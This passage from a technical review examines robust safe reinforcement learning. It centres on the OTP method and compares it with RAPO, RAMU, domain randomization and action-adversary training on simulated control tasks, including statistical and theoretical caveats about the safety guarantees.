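| +0.1 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 75.9 |

Any small change in θ lowers the worst case, so its current value is the best one nearby. An algorithm that found only distribution A would calculate a slope of +3, raise θ and lower the worst case.

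Hafsi and colleagues handle this by calculating a separate slope for each direction of change. For an increase in θ, the correct slope is the lowest among all the worst-case distributions, here −1. For a decrease, it is the highest, here 3, so the worst case falls at a rate of 3 as θ goes down. They work backwards from the last step of the episode and combine the effect of θ on the current action with its effect on later values.

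Their uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius for each state and action. They assume a fixed number of steps and bounded state and action spaces. With finitely many states and actions, they prove that their exact algorithm never lowers the worst-case return from one round to the next, and that it approaches policies that no small change can improve, though these may not be the best overall. With continuous states, the ordinary gradient formula holds only under further conditions, including a unique worst case.

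Hafsi and colleagues report that, on small problems with known exact solutions, their method came close to the best robust policies and was less accurate when they left out part of the backward calculation. They also ran a version with neural networks on a continuous control task. The main contribution is the theory, and tests on small problems are weak evidence of how the method would perform on robots with dozens of coordinates.

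OTP doesn't need this kind of slope, because its policy update only compares sampled actions. But ties between worst cases can be a problem for methods that follow the slope of the return, even in a deterministic environment.

Hafsi and colleagues also place their work among other recent Wasserstein methods. In 2024, Neufeld and Sester published a robust form of Q-learning that stores a separate value for each state-action pair, which limits it to small problems. In 2026, Coache and Jaimungal developed an actor-critic algorithm that accounts for every model in a Wasserstein ball and evaluates policies by a risk measure instead of average return.

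### Reweighting a collection of simulators

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (April 2026) returns to changing the simulator, but without optimal transport. Its algorithm, RAPO, uses an uncertainty set containing the distributions within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the nominal one. Such a set would contain only the nominal simulator if that were a single deterministic simulator. RAPO avoids this by drawing next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, so the nominal distribution has several possible outcomes and the worst case gives more weight to the bad ones.

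As with optimal transport, duality reduces the search to a single number, here called η:

$$\inf_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V]=\sup_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\Big\}$$

The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor proportional to e^(−ηV), so low-value states become more likely. The example below uses three simulators with different pole lengths, equal starting weights and η = 0.5.

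| Pole length | Value of next state | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 78 | 33% | 24% |
| 1.00 | 80 | 33% | 9% |
| 1.25 | 76 | 33% | 67% |

The average value falls from 78 to 76.85, and the new weights have a divergence of about 0.27 from the old ones. Putting all the weight on the longest pole would require a divergence of log 3, or about 1.10.

Finding the best η for every transition would be slow, so RAPO trains a small adversarial network to predict it from the state and action, and then adjusts the prediction to fit the budget. Small errors in η barely change the estimate, because the expression in braces is flat around its maximum. If the network predicted 0.4 instead of 0.5 in the example, the estimate would be 76.83 instead of 76.85. The paper proves that the change in the learning target is at most proportional to the square of the error in η, and that repeated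 updates still converge to a single answer.

RAPO's second mechanism draws more often from simulators with pole lengths that the current policy handles badly, whereas domain randomization would typically treat all pole lengths alike. A separate divergence limit keeps the sampling weights from moving too far towards a few extreme simulators.

The paper criticises adversarial methods that test a finite number of environments, since the true worst case may lie between them. RAPO has a similar limit because its targets reweight next states that the simulators have produced. In the example, the worst-case value therefore can't fall below 76, even if a slightly longer pole would lead to 70. A method that shifts states can go beyond its samples, but it may reach states that don't exist.

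In the paper's experiments, RAPO outperformed other robust methods under unfamiliar physics and kept its performance under the training conditions. Unlike domain randomization, it requires a simulator that can compute transitions from the same state under several versions of the physics.

### Adding a safety budget

All these methods optimise a single objective, either a reward or a task cost. Some would be easy to extend to a constrained problem, while others would be awkward to extend.

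The slope penalty is the simplest method to extend to safety costs. The worst safety cost in the box is approximately V_c + ε‖∇V_c‖₁, so a safe agent would need only a second critic, with the penalty added instead of subtracted. Hou and colleagues already look for the next state with the highest future cost, and their target has the same form as the robust target for safety cost. RAPO could use a second η with the signs reversed.

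Changing the physics during data collection is harder to combine with a safety budget. A short pole may be worst for reward and a long one for safety cost, and the agent can act with only one pole at a time. The method of Abdullah and colleagues would therefore need two searches and two sets of episodes. OTP shifts states instead, so it can compute both worst cases from the same recorded transition.

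| Method | What it perturbs | How it finds the worst case | Simulator access | Safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | Physical parameters, fixed for the episode | Slopes estimated from simulator runs | Adjustable physics | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Each next state | Gradient steps for the shift and λ | Nominal environment only | No |
| Kuang and colleagues | Each next state, within a box | Penalty on the critic's slope | Nominal environment only | No |
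| OTP | Each next state | Two perturbation networks | Nominal environment only | Yes |
| Hafsi and colleagues | Next-state distributions | Duality, with a slope for each direction | Nominal model; the exact version needs its probabilities | No |
| *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* | Weights of simulators and their next states | Network that predicts η, plus reweighting | Several simulators with different physics | No |

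## How agents trained with OTP performed in altered simulators

Queeney and colleagues trained agents in unaltered simulators and tested them with longer and shorter poles and bodies, and with lighter and heavier torsos. Agents trained with OTP stayed within their safety budget in 87% of these tests, compared with 51% for agents with ordinary safe training. OTP outperformed other robust methods by a smaller margin, and all of the evidence comes from one research group and five simulated tasks.

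### Five tasks and their test environments

The tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems that Dulac-Arnold and co-workers published in 2020. One is the cart-and-pole problem. The others use a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, each with one walking task and one running task.

| Task | A step is unsafe when | Safety coefficient | Parameter changed in tests | Nominal value | Test range |
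|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | the cart leaves the permitted stretch | 0.30 | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Walker Walk | a joint moves too fast | 0.25 | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Walker Run | a joint moves too fast | 0.30 | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 |
| Quadruped Walk | a joint angle leaves its permitted range | 0.15 | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |
| Quadruped Run | a joint angle leaves its permitted range | 0.30 | Torso density | 1,000 | 500–1,500 |

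The *safety coefficient* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strict the safety rule is, with lower values being stricter. The OTP experiments copy the design of Queeney and Benosman (2023), *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, including its coefficients. Queeney and Benosman tried four coefficients from 0.15 to 0.30 and compared an ordinary safe agent with one that had no safety limit. They kept the strictest coefficient at which the safe agent still earned as much reward. For the two running tasks, they chose the coefficient with the smallest gap in reward between the two agents.

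OTP wasn't used to make this choice, so the choice doesn't directly favour OTP. However, it produces tasks in which agents can be safe without losing much reward, at least in the nominal environment. A cautious method may look less attractive on tasks where safety and reward conflict more.

Each method trained 25 policies, one for each combination of five tasks and five random seeds, for a million steps each. Each policy then ran for 10 episodes in each test environment, with the same safety budget of 100 unsafe steps per episode.

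### The overall results

The main measure is the share of tests in which a policy stayed within the budget. Each test pairs one of 25 policies with one test environment, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the policies were safe in every test environment.

Queeney and colleagues divided each reward and safety cost result by the average for ordinary safe agents in the same task and test environment, then averaged these ratios. This gives extra weight to improvements where the ordinary agents did badly. Suppose an ordinary agent earns a reward of 100 in one environment and 900 in another, and a robust agent earns 150 and 850. Both earn 1,000 in total, but the robust agent's average ratio is 1.22.

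| Training method | Tests within budget | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51%* | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Action adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95* | 0.28 |
| Action adversary, 5% of steps | 82%* | 1.05 | 0.48* |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 76%* | 1.14* | 0.72* |
| Domain randomization, other parameter | 55%* | 1.02 | 1.02* |
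| Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty | 80%* | 1.08 | 0.51* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from OTP. All the methods used the same policy update, CRPO, so they differ only in how they handle changes in the environment.

Ordinary agents stayed within the safety limit 97% of the time in the nominal environment during training, so most of their failures in the tests came from the changed physics. Agents trained with OTP usually earned less reward than ordinary agents in the nominal environment, but over the whole test range they earned 6% more on average and had about a third of the safety cost.

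The paper doesn't compare OTP with an ordinary agent trained on a tighter budget, such as 50 unsafe steps instead of 100. Tightening the budget is a simpler way to get a similar safety margin. Without this comparison, one can't tell how much of the gain comes from where OTP places its margin and how much from caution alone.

### Training against an action adversary

In the action-robust training that Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced in 2019, an adversary overrides the agent's action at random steps. In the experiments by Queeney and colleagues, the adversary is a second policy network that learns to raise the safety cost. It receives one update for every 10 agent updates.

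The adversary has a 10% chance of intervening at each step, so it controls about 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode. If the cart is close to the edge of the permitted stretch, one push from the adversary can take it outside. The agent therefore learns to keep its distance. The tests have no adversary, so the agent chooses every action itself.

Agents trained this way stayed within budget in 88% of tests, compared with 87% for OTP. Neither this difference nor the difference in safety cost is significant, but the agents trained with the adversary earned significantly less reward than OTP's. They were the only robust agents to earn less on average than the ordinary ones. With a probability of 5%, their reward rose to about the same level as OTP's, but they stayed within budget in only 82% of tests.

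Queeney and colleagues conclude that OTP combines the safety of the stronger adversary with the reward of the weaker one. The averages support this. The midpoint between the two adversaries is about 85% of tests within budget, a reward of 1.00 and a safety cost of 0.38, and OTP does better on all three measures.

Which method was safer depended on the machine, though. On the four-legged robot, agents trained with the 10% adversary had almost no safety cost in the tests, while OTP was more reliably safe on the other three tasks, which used the cart and the walker. If the adversary's agents passed every test on the four-legged robot and each task counts equally, they passed about 80% of the tests on the other three. The overall averages of 87% and 88% are therefore close partly because of the mix of tasks.

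The adversary also makes training less safe. At the end of training, the agents facing an adversary had the highest safety cost of all the methods, even on the four-legged robot, because this cost includes the unsafe steps the adversary causes. Agents trained with OTP had the lowest.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization maximises the agent's average performance over all the simulators it trains in. Queeney and colleagues sampled the varied parameter uniformly from the middle half of the test range. For the cart and pole, the pole's length ranged from 0.875 to 1.125 in training and from 0.75 to 1.25 in testing. The agents had therefore trained on half of the test range, an advantage that OTP didn't have.

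These agents earned the most reward, 14% more than ordinary agents and significantly more than those trained with OTP. But they stayed within budget in only 76% of tests. Queeney and colleagues think this is probably because the agents were trained to meet the budget on average. Suppose an agent averages 60 unsafe steps with a short pole, 90 with a medium one and 150 with a long one. Its overall average is 100, so it meets the budget in training even though it is unsafe with the long pole.

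The range of training conditions matters too. In Walker Run and Quadruped Run, the agents often broke the limit in test environments outside the training range. An engineer who expected pole lengths from 0.75 to 1.25 would probably train on that whole range, but Queeney and colleagues didn't test this.

One experiment tested what happens when an engineer randomizes the wrong parameter in training. Agents trained with varying pole mass on the cart, or varying ground friction on the walker and the four-legged robot, then faced the usual tests, which changed pole length, torso length and torso density. They stayed within budget in 55% of tests, barely more than ordinary agents. On the cart and pole, they exceeded the budget more often than ordinary agents.

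This supports the main argument for OTP, that it doesn't require guessing what will change. Still, the two versions are extreme cases. In one, the engineer knows exactly which parameter will change, and in the other, the engineer randomizes only a parameter that stays fixed. Neither Queeney and colleagues nor Kuang and colleagues trained agents with several parameters varying at once.

Domain randomization can also account for safety more than it did here. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomization as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Its method also trains on randomized simulators, but builds the uncertainty about the real system into the safety constraint.

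### Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty

Of these methods, *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty* (RAMU) is the most similar to OTP. It also collects data only in the nominal environment and shifts the recorded next states before computing the Bellman targets. But it draws the shifts at random, whereas OTP trains networks to find harmful ones.

For each recorded transition, the algorithm of Queeney and Benosman draws five random shifts. Each one changes the movement in every coordinate by a random percentage between −20% and +20%, or 10% on average. The algorithm then ranks the five shifted states from worst to best and takes a weighted average of their Bellman targets. The weight of the state ranked i is

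$$w_i=g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{5}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\right),\qquad g(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+0.75\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number 0.75 sets the degree of caution. At zero, all five weights would be 20%.

Suppose the cart moves from 1.00 to 1.10 metres, where the safety value is 8 and rises by 100 per metre. The table shows five possible draws in which only the position changes.

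| Random change to the movement | Safety value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| +18% | 9.8 | 46% |
| +9% | 8.9 | 23% |
| +2% | 8.2 | 15% |
| −5% | 7.5 | 10% |
| −16% | 6.4 | 6% |

The weighted average is 8.93, and the target for a step with no safety cost is 0.99 × 8.93 = 8.84. For the reward, the states with the lowest reward values get the most weight instead. Queeney and Benosman prove that this kind of averaging amounts to preparing for the worst reweighting of the possible transition models. This requirement is less strict than OTP's because bad models get more weight, but never all of it.

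OTP agents stayed within budget in 87% of tests, significantly more than RAMU's 80%, and their safety cost was significantly lower. RAMU's reward was slightly higher, but not significantly. OTP was more reliably safe in four of the five tasks. Queeney and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, in which OTP gives the stronger guarantee.

However, the comparison depends heavily on the chosen settings. OTP used shifts of 2% and RAMU shifts of 10%, but these sizes are not directly comparable because OTP can push every coordinate in its harmful direction at once, while RAMU's random shifts in many coordinates partly cancel out. The next table shows the average rise in the safety value if a 1% change in any coordinate's movement changes that value by 0.01.

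| Number of coordinates | OTP, 2% shifts | RAMU, 10% shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With these settings, RAMU is the more cautious method when the state has few coordinates, and OTP is when it has many. Part of OTP's advantage may therefore come from stronger shifts, which RAMU could also use. Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU with average shifts from 5% to 20% on the two running tasks and found that larger shifts made the agents safer but lowered their reward. They chose 10% because it gave good safety with little loss of reward. For OTP, Queeney and colleagues report results only for 2% shifts. Zhu and colleagues note that the radius determines how conservative the policy is. Results for several sizes would therefore show whether OTP offers more safety for the same reward or was just set to be more cautious.

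### How much random shifts achieve

Queeney and Benosman also tested a version of RAMU that gives the five random shifts equal weight. Although this version puts no extra weight on bad outcomes, its agents stayed within budget in 74% of tests, with a reward of 1.05 and a safety cost of 0.67. They stayed within budget in 23 percentage points more tests than agents from ordinary safe training, compared with a gain of 36 points for OTP.

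Random shifts help even though they are as likely to be favourable as harmful, probably because they make the agent treat positions just outside the unsafe zone as risky. Suppose the recorded next position is 1.10 metres and the unsafe zone begins at 1.11. Random shifts of up to 20% put the cart anywhere from 1.08 to 1.12, and a quarter of these positions are unsafe. The average safety value at 1.10 therefore rises even though the recorded transition was safe.

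Queeney and colleagues also did not test OTP with random shifts of the same size in place of those from the perturbation networks. If random shifts had done nearly as well, the search for the worst shift would have added little. The results for RAMU suggest that the search does help, since OTP and the cautious version of RAMU both did better than the version of RAMU with equal weights. But OTP and RAMU also differ in the size of their shifts, so how much of the gain comes from the search is unknown.

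### Repeating the test with another policy update

Queeney and colleagues repeated the comparison between ordinary safe training and OTP, this time using a Lagrangian update, which penalises safety cost instead of switching between goals as CRPO does. An asterisk in this table marks a significant difference from OTP with the same update. The reward and safety cost are still relative to ordinary safe training with CRPO.

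| Update and method | Within budget during training | Tests within budget | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO, ordinary | 97%* | 51%* | 1.00* | 1.00* |
| CRPO, OTP | 98% | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Lagrangian, ordinary | 85%* | 62%* | 1.02 | 0.83* |
| Lagrangian, OTP | 91% | 92% | 1.05 | 0.25 |

OTP raised the share of tests within budget by 30 percentage points with the Lagrangian update, close to the 36-point rise with CRPO. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one way of updating the policy. The gain in reward was smaller and not significant.

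Both Lagrangian versions were safer in the tests than their CRPO counterparts, although they broke the limit more often during training. Most of this difference comes from Quadruped Walk. Queeney and colleagues suggest that the extra unsafe exploration may have helped the agents learn. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it is plausible because an agent that has rarely been in unsafe states has little data for estimating the safety values of those states.

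### What the significance tests can show

The asterisks come from paired t-tests at the 5% level. A paired test compares two methods under matching conditions, such as the same task and test environment, to check whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Pairing makes sense here because some environments are much harder than others. The journal version improves on the first version of the paper by adding these tests. It also shades a full standard error around the curves in its plots, up from half of one in the first version.

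In the table of overall results, 13 of the 18 comparisons with OTP were significant. If no method really differed from OTP, about one would appear significant by chance, so the number of comparisons is very unlikely to explain the main results.

A more serious worry is that the results aren't independent. A policy that is safe with a pole length of 1.20 is usually also safe with one of 1.15, so testing both adds little information. Suppose each of 25 policies runs in nine test environments, and the differences between two methods have a correlation of 0.8 across environments. The 225 results then contain about as much information as 30 independent ones. The paper doesn't specify how its statistical tests handle this, and they overstate the evidence if they treat all the results as independent.

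With only five seeds per task, one or two unlucky training runs could account for much of the five to seven point gaps between OTP and its closest rivals. The gap between 51% and 87% is probably too large for this to matter. The lack of a significant difference between 87% and 88% doesn't prove that the two methods are equally safe, especially as their results differ so much between tasks.

Statistical significance also doesn't measure practical importance. OTP's agents met the limit during 98% of training and ordinary agents during 97%, a significant but very small difference. The tests account only for chance variation within these five tasks, so they can't establish that OTP would do equally well on other machines or with other kinds of change.

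### How far the test conditions reach

The percentages depend on the range of conditions that Queeney and colleagues chose. Suppose a policy is safe for every pole length from 0.85 to 1.20, and the test lengths are evenly spaced.

| Test range | Tests within budget |
|---|---|
| 0.90–1.10 | 100% |
| 0.75–1.25 | 70% |
| 0.50–1.50 | 35% |

The policy is the same in each row. A score of 87% is not the probability that an agent will be safe on a real machine, because small changes are usually much more common there than large ones, and some of the test conditions are extreme. The walker's torso, for example, ranges from a third of its normal length to five thirds. For planning, it would be more useful to know how far each parameter can change before the agent breaks its limit.

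Each test also changes only one parameter. Real machines tend to face several changes at once, such as a load, worn joints and a wet floor. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared robust methods under a wide range of disturbances and found that combinations did more harm than any single one. On a simulated hopper and an arm that pushes objects, the two strongest methods fell below half of their normal score when several disturbances were combined. OTP wasn't among these methods, but the result is a reason to doubt that single-parameter tests predict performance under combined changes.

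The tests also cover a narrow range of changes. Pole length, torso length and torso density all affect how the body responds to forces, which suits OTP's percentage-based shifts. No test involves a gust of wind, a sudden push or a delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, delays alone reduced the hopper's score by about two-thirds. The OTP experiments vary pole mass and ground friction only to train domain randomization on the wrong parameters, so they don't show how OTP handles changes in either.

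The simulators are also deterministic, which Queeney and colleagues acknowledge as one of the limits of their experiments. A real walking robot slips unpredictably, and its motors never respond exactly the same way twice. Despite its name, the Real-World RL Suite doesn't address real problems directly. *Gym4ReaL*, a later set of benchmarks, groups it with suites that simulate some of the challenges of real tasks in virtual environments.

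### Who has tested OTP since

Queeney and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. They used the same networks and policy update for each method, which is fair, and published their code. But a method's developers usually know best how to tune it, so the competing methods may do better when run by people who specialise in them. For instance, the action adversary used default settings that Tessler and co-workers had chosen for problems without a safety budget.

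The RAMU paper isn't an independent check. Queeney is the first author of both papers, and the two papers report identical figures for ordinary safe training, both kinds of domain randomization and the 5% adversary. The OTP paper therefore probably reuses the same training runs.

No independent replication of the OTP results seems to have appeared by October 2026, and later comparisons don't include the method. Ma and colleagues tested their algorithm for robust constrained problems on a simulated cheetah, comparing it with a robust policy gradient method and a robust method that penalises violations, but not with OTP. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a cheetah, but limits the highest safety cost instead of the total, and its baselines don't include OTP. The library by Chen and colleagues contains 17 robust methods, including RAMU, SPiDR and domain randomization,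 but not OTP.

Experiments in that library offer some indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues compared five methods on a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated arm that opens a drawer. Only the methods that combine robustness with safety, RAMU and especially SPiDR, did well on both performance and safety in both tasks. On the drawer task, domain randomization performed as well as SPiDR, but none of its episodes stayed within the safety budget, compared with 84% for SPiDR. Queeney and colleagues also found that domain randomization earns high rewards but does poorly on safety. The contrast is starker here, probably because Chen and colleagues trained it without a safety budget, while Queeney and colleagues used one.

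## When the safety guarantee carries over to a new environment

Under the safety guarantee behind OTP, a policy's expected safety cost in a new environment stays within the budget if the uncertainty set contains that environment's transition model and the policy solves the robust problem. Queeney and colleagues state both conditions and don't expect their policies to stay safe in every test environment. Their experiments measure how often the policies were safe but don't check whether either condition held.

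A policy may also be safe in environments outside the uncertainty set, though the guarantee does not cover them. The policy does not have to be the best one to be safe, because the worst-case reward affects only performance.

### Whether the set contains the new environment

Queeney and colleagues don't show that their test environments lie within the radius. With simulators of the training and test environments, one can estimate whether they do by putting both in the same state, applying the same action and comparing the next states. If both simulators are deterministic, only one coupling exists, so the transport cost between the two next states is the optimal transport cost for that state and action.

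For the cart and pole, a rough calculation that ignores friction and the pole's small effect on the cart is enough. The pole's angular acceleration is then inversely proportional to its length, so over one short step, a different length affects how much the rotation speed changes but hardly affects the other three coordinates. The table uses OTP's percentage-based cost with a radius of 0.0004.

| Pole length | Effect on the change in rotation speed | Transport cost | Multiple of the radius |
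|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +33% | 0.028 | 69 |
| 1.04 | −3.8% | 0.00037 | 0.9 |
| 1.10 | −9.1% | 0.0021 | 5 |
| 1.25 | −20% | 0.010 | 25 |

Only lengths from about 0.96 to 1.04 fall within the radius, and the 4% cap on each shift gives the same range. By this estimate, the guarantee could cover about a sixth of the test range. If the other tasks are similar, most of OTP's 87% success rate comes from environments that the guarantee doesn't cover. The caution that agents learn from small shifts seems to help against larger changes too, but the theory doesn't explain why.

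The set limits the difference at every state and action, but for a given policy the limit only needs to hold at the states and actions it encounters in the new environment. If it does, replacing the new transition model with the nominal one everywhere else gives a model that belongs to the rectangular set and has the same safety cost for that policy. The comparison should therefore use states that the trained policy visits in the new simulator. If 1,000 independently chosen transitions all lie within the radius, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the policy's transitions lie outside it, which still allows about three such steps in an episode of 1,000.

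Random simulators must be run repeatedly from each state and action. Giving both simulators the same random numbers pairs their outcomes, and the average transport cost of these pairs is an upper limit on the optimal transport cost. If the average is below the radius, the new model is in the set, up to sampling error. An average above the radius is inconclusive, because another pairing might have a lower average cost.

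An engineer can't reset a real machine to an exact earlier state, but can record its transitions and replay each state and action in the simulator. Sensor noise will distort the comparison between the real and simulated results.

### How small differences add up

A robot that deviates slightly from its simulator at every step can end up far from where the simulator predicted. For a fixed policy, we can bound how much this changes the safety value. Let V be the safety value function in the nominal environment and V′ the one in the new environment. Assume that V changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two environments' next-state distributions is at most ε at every state and action.

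Both values include the same safety cost for the current step, so they differ only in what follows:

$$V'(s)-V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p'}\big[V'(s')-V(s')\big]+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p'}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here p′ is the new transition model and p̂ the nominal one. The expression in the first inner expectation compares the two value functions at the same next state, so it can't exceed D, the largest gap between them at any state. The difference in round brackets compares one value function under two distributions. Turning one distribution into the other moves probability by ε on average, which changes the expected value by at most Lε. Therefore

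$$D\le\gamma\,(D+L\varepsilon)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 99Lε. Suppose the safety value rises by 100 per metre, and the cart lands 2 millimetres from its nominal next position at every step. Each shift changes the safety value by at most 0.2, but the limit on the total change is 19.8, about twice the discounted budget of 10. To keep that limit below 1, the shift would have to stay below about a tenth of a millimetre per step.

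The bound assumes the steepest slope and the most harmful direction at every step, so it usually overstates the change. A policy that quickly corrects small errors has a flatter safety value function and therefore a smaller L. For SPiDR, As and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, but it uses the slope of the safety value in the real environment and averages the distance over the states the policy visits in simulation.

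No finite L exists if the safety value jumps, as it can at the edge of the permitted stretch. Suppose the cart stops 1 millimetre inside the edge in the nominal environment and 1 millimetre outside it in the new one. This 2-millimetre difference raises the discounted safety cost from 0 to nearly 100.

### Choosing the radius

Queeney and colleagues leave the choice of radius to the user. An engineer who can simulate the expected changes, such as the heaviest load or the most worn joint, could get a starting value by measuring the largest transport cost across paired transitions and adding a margin.

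Covering all pole lengths from 0.75 to 1.25 would take a radius of about 0.028. This corresponds to typical shifts of 17%, compared with 2% in the OTP experiments, and there may be no policy that meets the budget against shifts that large. An engineer with such a simulator could also train on the expected changes directly. OTP is most useful when there is no such simulator, but the radius is then hardest to set this way.

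In distributionally robust optimisation, one can also choose the radius statistically, so that the set contains the true distribution with high probability given a number of samples from it. The radius then shrinks as the number of samples grows. This method accounts for sampling error, which is a different problem from a change in the environment. More data from the nominal environment would improve the estimate of the nominal transition model, but would not show how a joint will wear next year.

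The accumulation bound can also convert a safety margin into an amount of environment change under which a policy stays safe. If a policy's discounted safety cost is 7.5 in the nominal environment, the budget is 10 and the slope is 100 per metre, the policy is safe wherever the next-state distributions differ by at most 2.5/9,900 metres, or about a quarter of a millimetre. This calculation applies to any policy, with or without robust training.

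### Caution about environments that can't exist

Even a well-chosen radius can make the safety requirement stricter than necessary when a single fixed parameter has changed, because rectangularity lets the pole's length vary from state to state. The invented numbers below show the discounted safety cost that a policy accumulates when the pole leans left and when it leans right. For simplicity, the total cost is the sum of the two.

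| Environment | Leaning left | Leaning right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal pole | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Short pole | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Long pole | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Rectangular worst case | 6 | 6 | 12 |

With a budget of 10, the policy is safe with every real pole but fails the robust constraint, so training would push the agent to give up reward unnecessarily.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaker assumptions. Under *s-rectangularity*, the worst case can still vary freely between states, but the choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Under *r-rectangularity*, every next-state distribution is a mixture of a fixed number of basic distributions, in proportions that depend on the state and action. The opponent chooses the basic distributions, and each choice affects all the states that use them.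 Both assumptions keep the problem tractable when there are finitely many states and actions.

Dropping such structure altogether makes the problem much harder. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. The proof takes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums and rewrites it as a robust decision problem.

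### Whether an algorithm can solve the robust problem

The guarantee also assumes that training has solved the robust constrained problem. Ma and colleagues showed with their counterexample that the penalised version can have a different optimal value. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) found in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that a gradient method can get stuck at a poor policy even if the two values agree.

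Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues give an example with two transition models, one of which is worst for the task cost and the other for the safety cost. Suppose that moving 1% of the probability from action 2 to action 1 lowers the task cost by 0.05 under the first model and raises the safety cost by 0.05 under the second. With a penalty of 1 per unit of safety cost, the two effects cancel, so following the gradient leaves the policy unchanged, although always choosing action 1 would be better. They prove that the penalised total for a policy stuck in this way can exceed the lowest possible total by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 18.6, while a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

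They proposed to avoid the cancellation by rewriting the problem in *epigraph form*:

$$\min_{y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{\pi}\ \max\big\{f(\pi)-y,\ h(\pi)\big\}\le 0$$

Here f is the worst-case task cost, h is the amount by which the worst-case safety cost exceeds the budget, and y is a target for the task cost. For a given y, the algorithm searches for a policy that minimizes the larger of f − y and h, so each update follows the gradient of only one of them. If both reach zero or less, the target is achievable and the algorithm tries a lower one; otherwise, it tries a higher one.

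The paper presented this algorithm as the first guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for robust constrained problems with finitely many states and actions. An erratum has since withdrawn that result. The proof relied on the false assumption that replacing a set of choices with all their averages never changes the worst case. For example, suppose one player picks −1 or 1, and an opponent then picks a number between −1 and 1 to make the product as large as possible. The product is always 1, but it would be 0 if the first player could pick the average, 0.

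Kitamura and colleagues (2026) show that the mistake can't simply be repaired. In an example with three states, two actions and two transition models, a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 does better than all similar policies, although another policy has a cost of only 0.1. A gradient method that starts at the 0.505 policy and takes small steps stays close to it. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for robust constrained problems is NP-hard, even with rectangular transition sets.

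Rectangularity is no longer enough to split the search into a small problem at each state, because reward and safety have separate worst cases. In the epigraph form, the opponent in effect chooses once, for the whole episode, whether to attack the task cost or the safety cost, and that choice links all the states.

With a rectangular set and finitely many states, one can efficiently compute the worst-case safety cost of any given policy. If there is only one safety cost, one can also find the policy that minimises it, because this is an ordinary robust problem without a constraint. Finding the most rewarding policy among the safe ones is harder, but an algorithm that fails to do so may still return a policy that meets the robust budget.

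Ma and colleagues take a similar approach in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* (RRPO), which applies CRPO, the switching method in OTP's main experiments, to robust constraints. The switching means RRPO never adds conflicting gradients together. They prove that it converges to an approximately optimal safe policy under certain conditions, with their best rate when the uncertainty set is small enough. The later hardness result means such a guarantee can't extend efficiently to every robust constrained problem. Ma and colleagues also point out that the gap between the penalised and original problems doesn't mean penalty methods must fail.

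OTP has no comparable proof for its neural networks. Its critic estimates the worst-case safety cost, but this estimate can be too low where a deterministic shift can't reproduce the worst distribution, or where the buffer-wide limit allows only small shifts. An estimate below the budget therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

### What the budget allows

Even if both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average safety cost, so it doesn't rule out a single disastrous episode. If a collision counts as one unsafe step, a budget of 100 permits an average of 100 collisions per episode.

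A much smaller budget helps in principle. If the safety cost counts collisions and its undiscounted average is at most 0.001 per episode, the probability of any collision in an episode is at most one in 1,000. But confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 episodes without a collision, and a fleet that ran 100,000 episodes could still have 100 collisions.

OTP also doesn't make exploration safe. Its virtual transitions don't stop an untrained policy from driving the cart off the permitted stretch. If the nominal environment is a real machine, these early mistakes happen on that machine.

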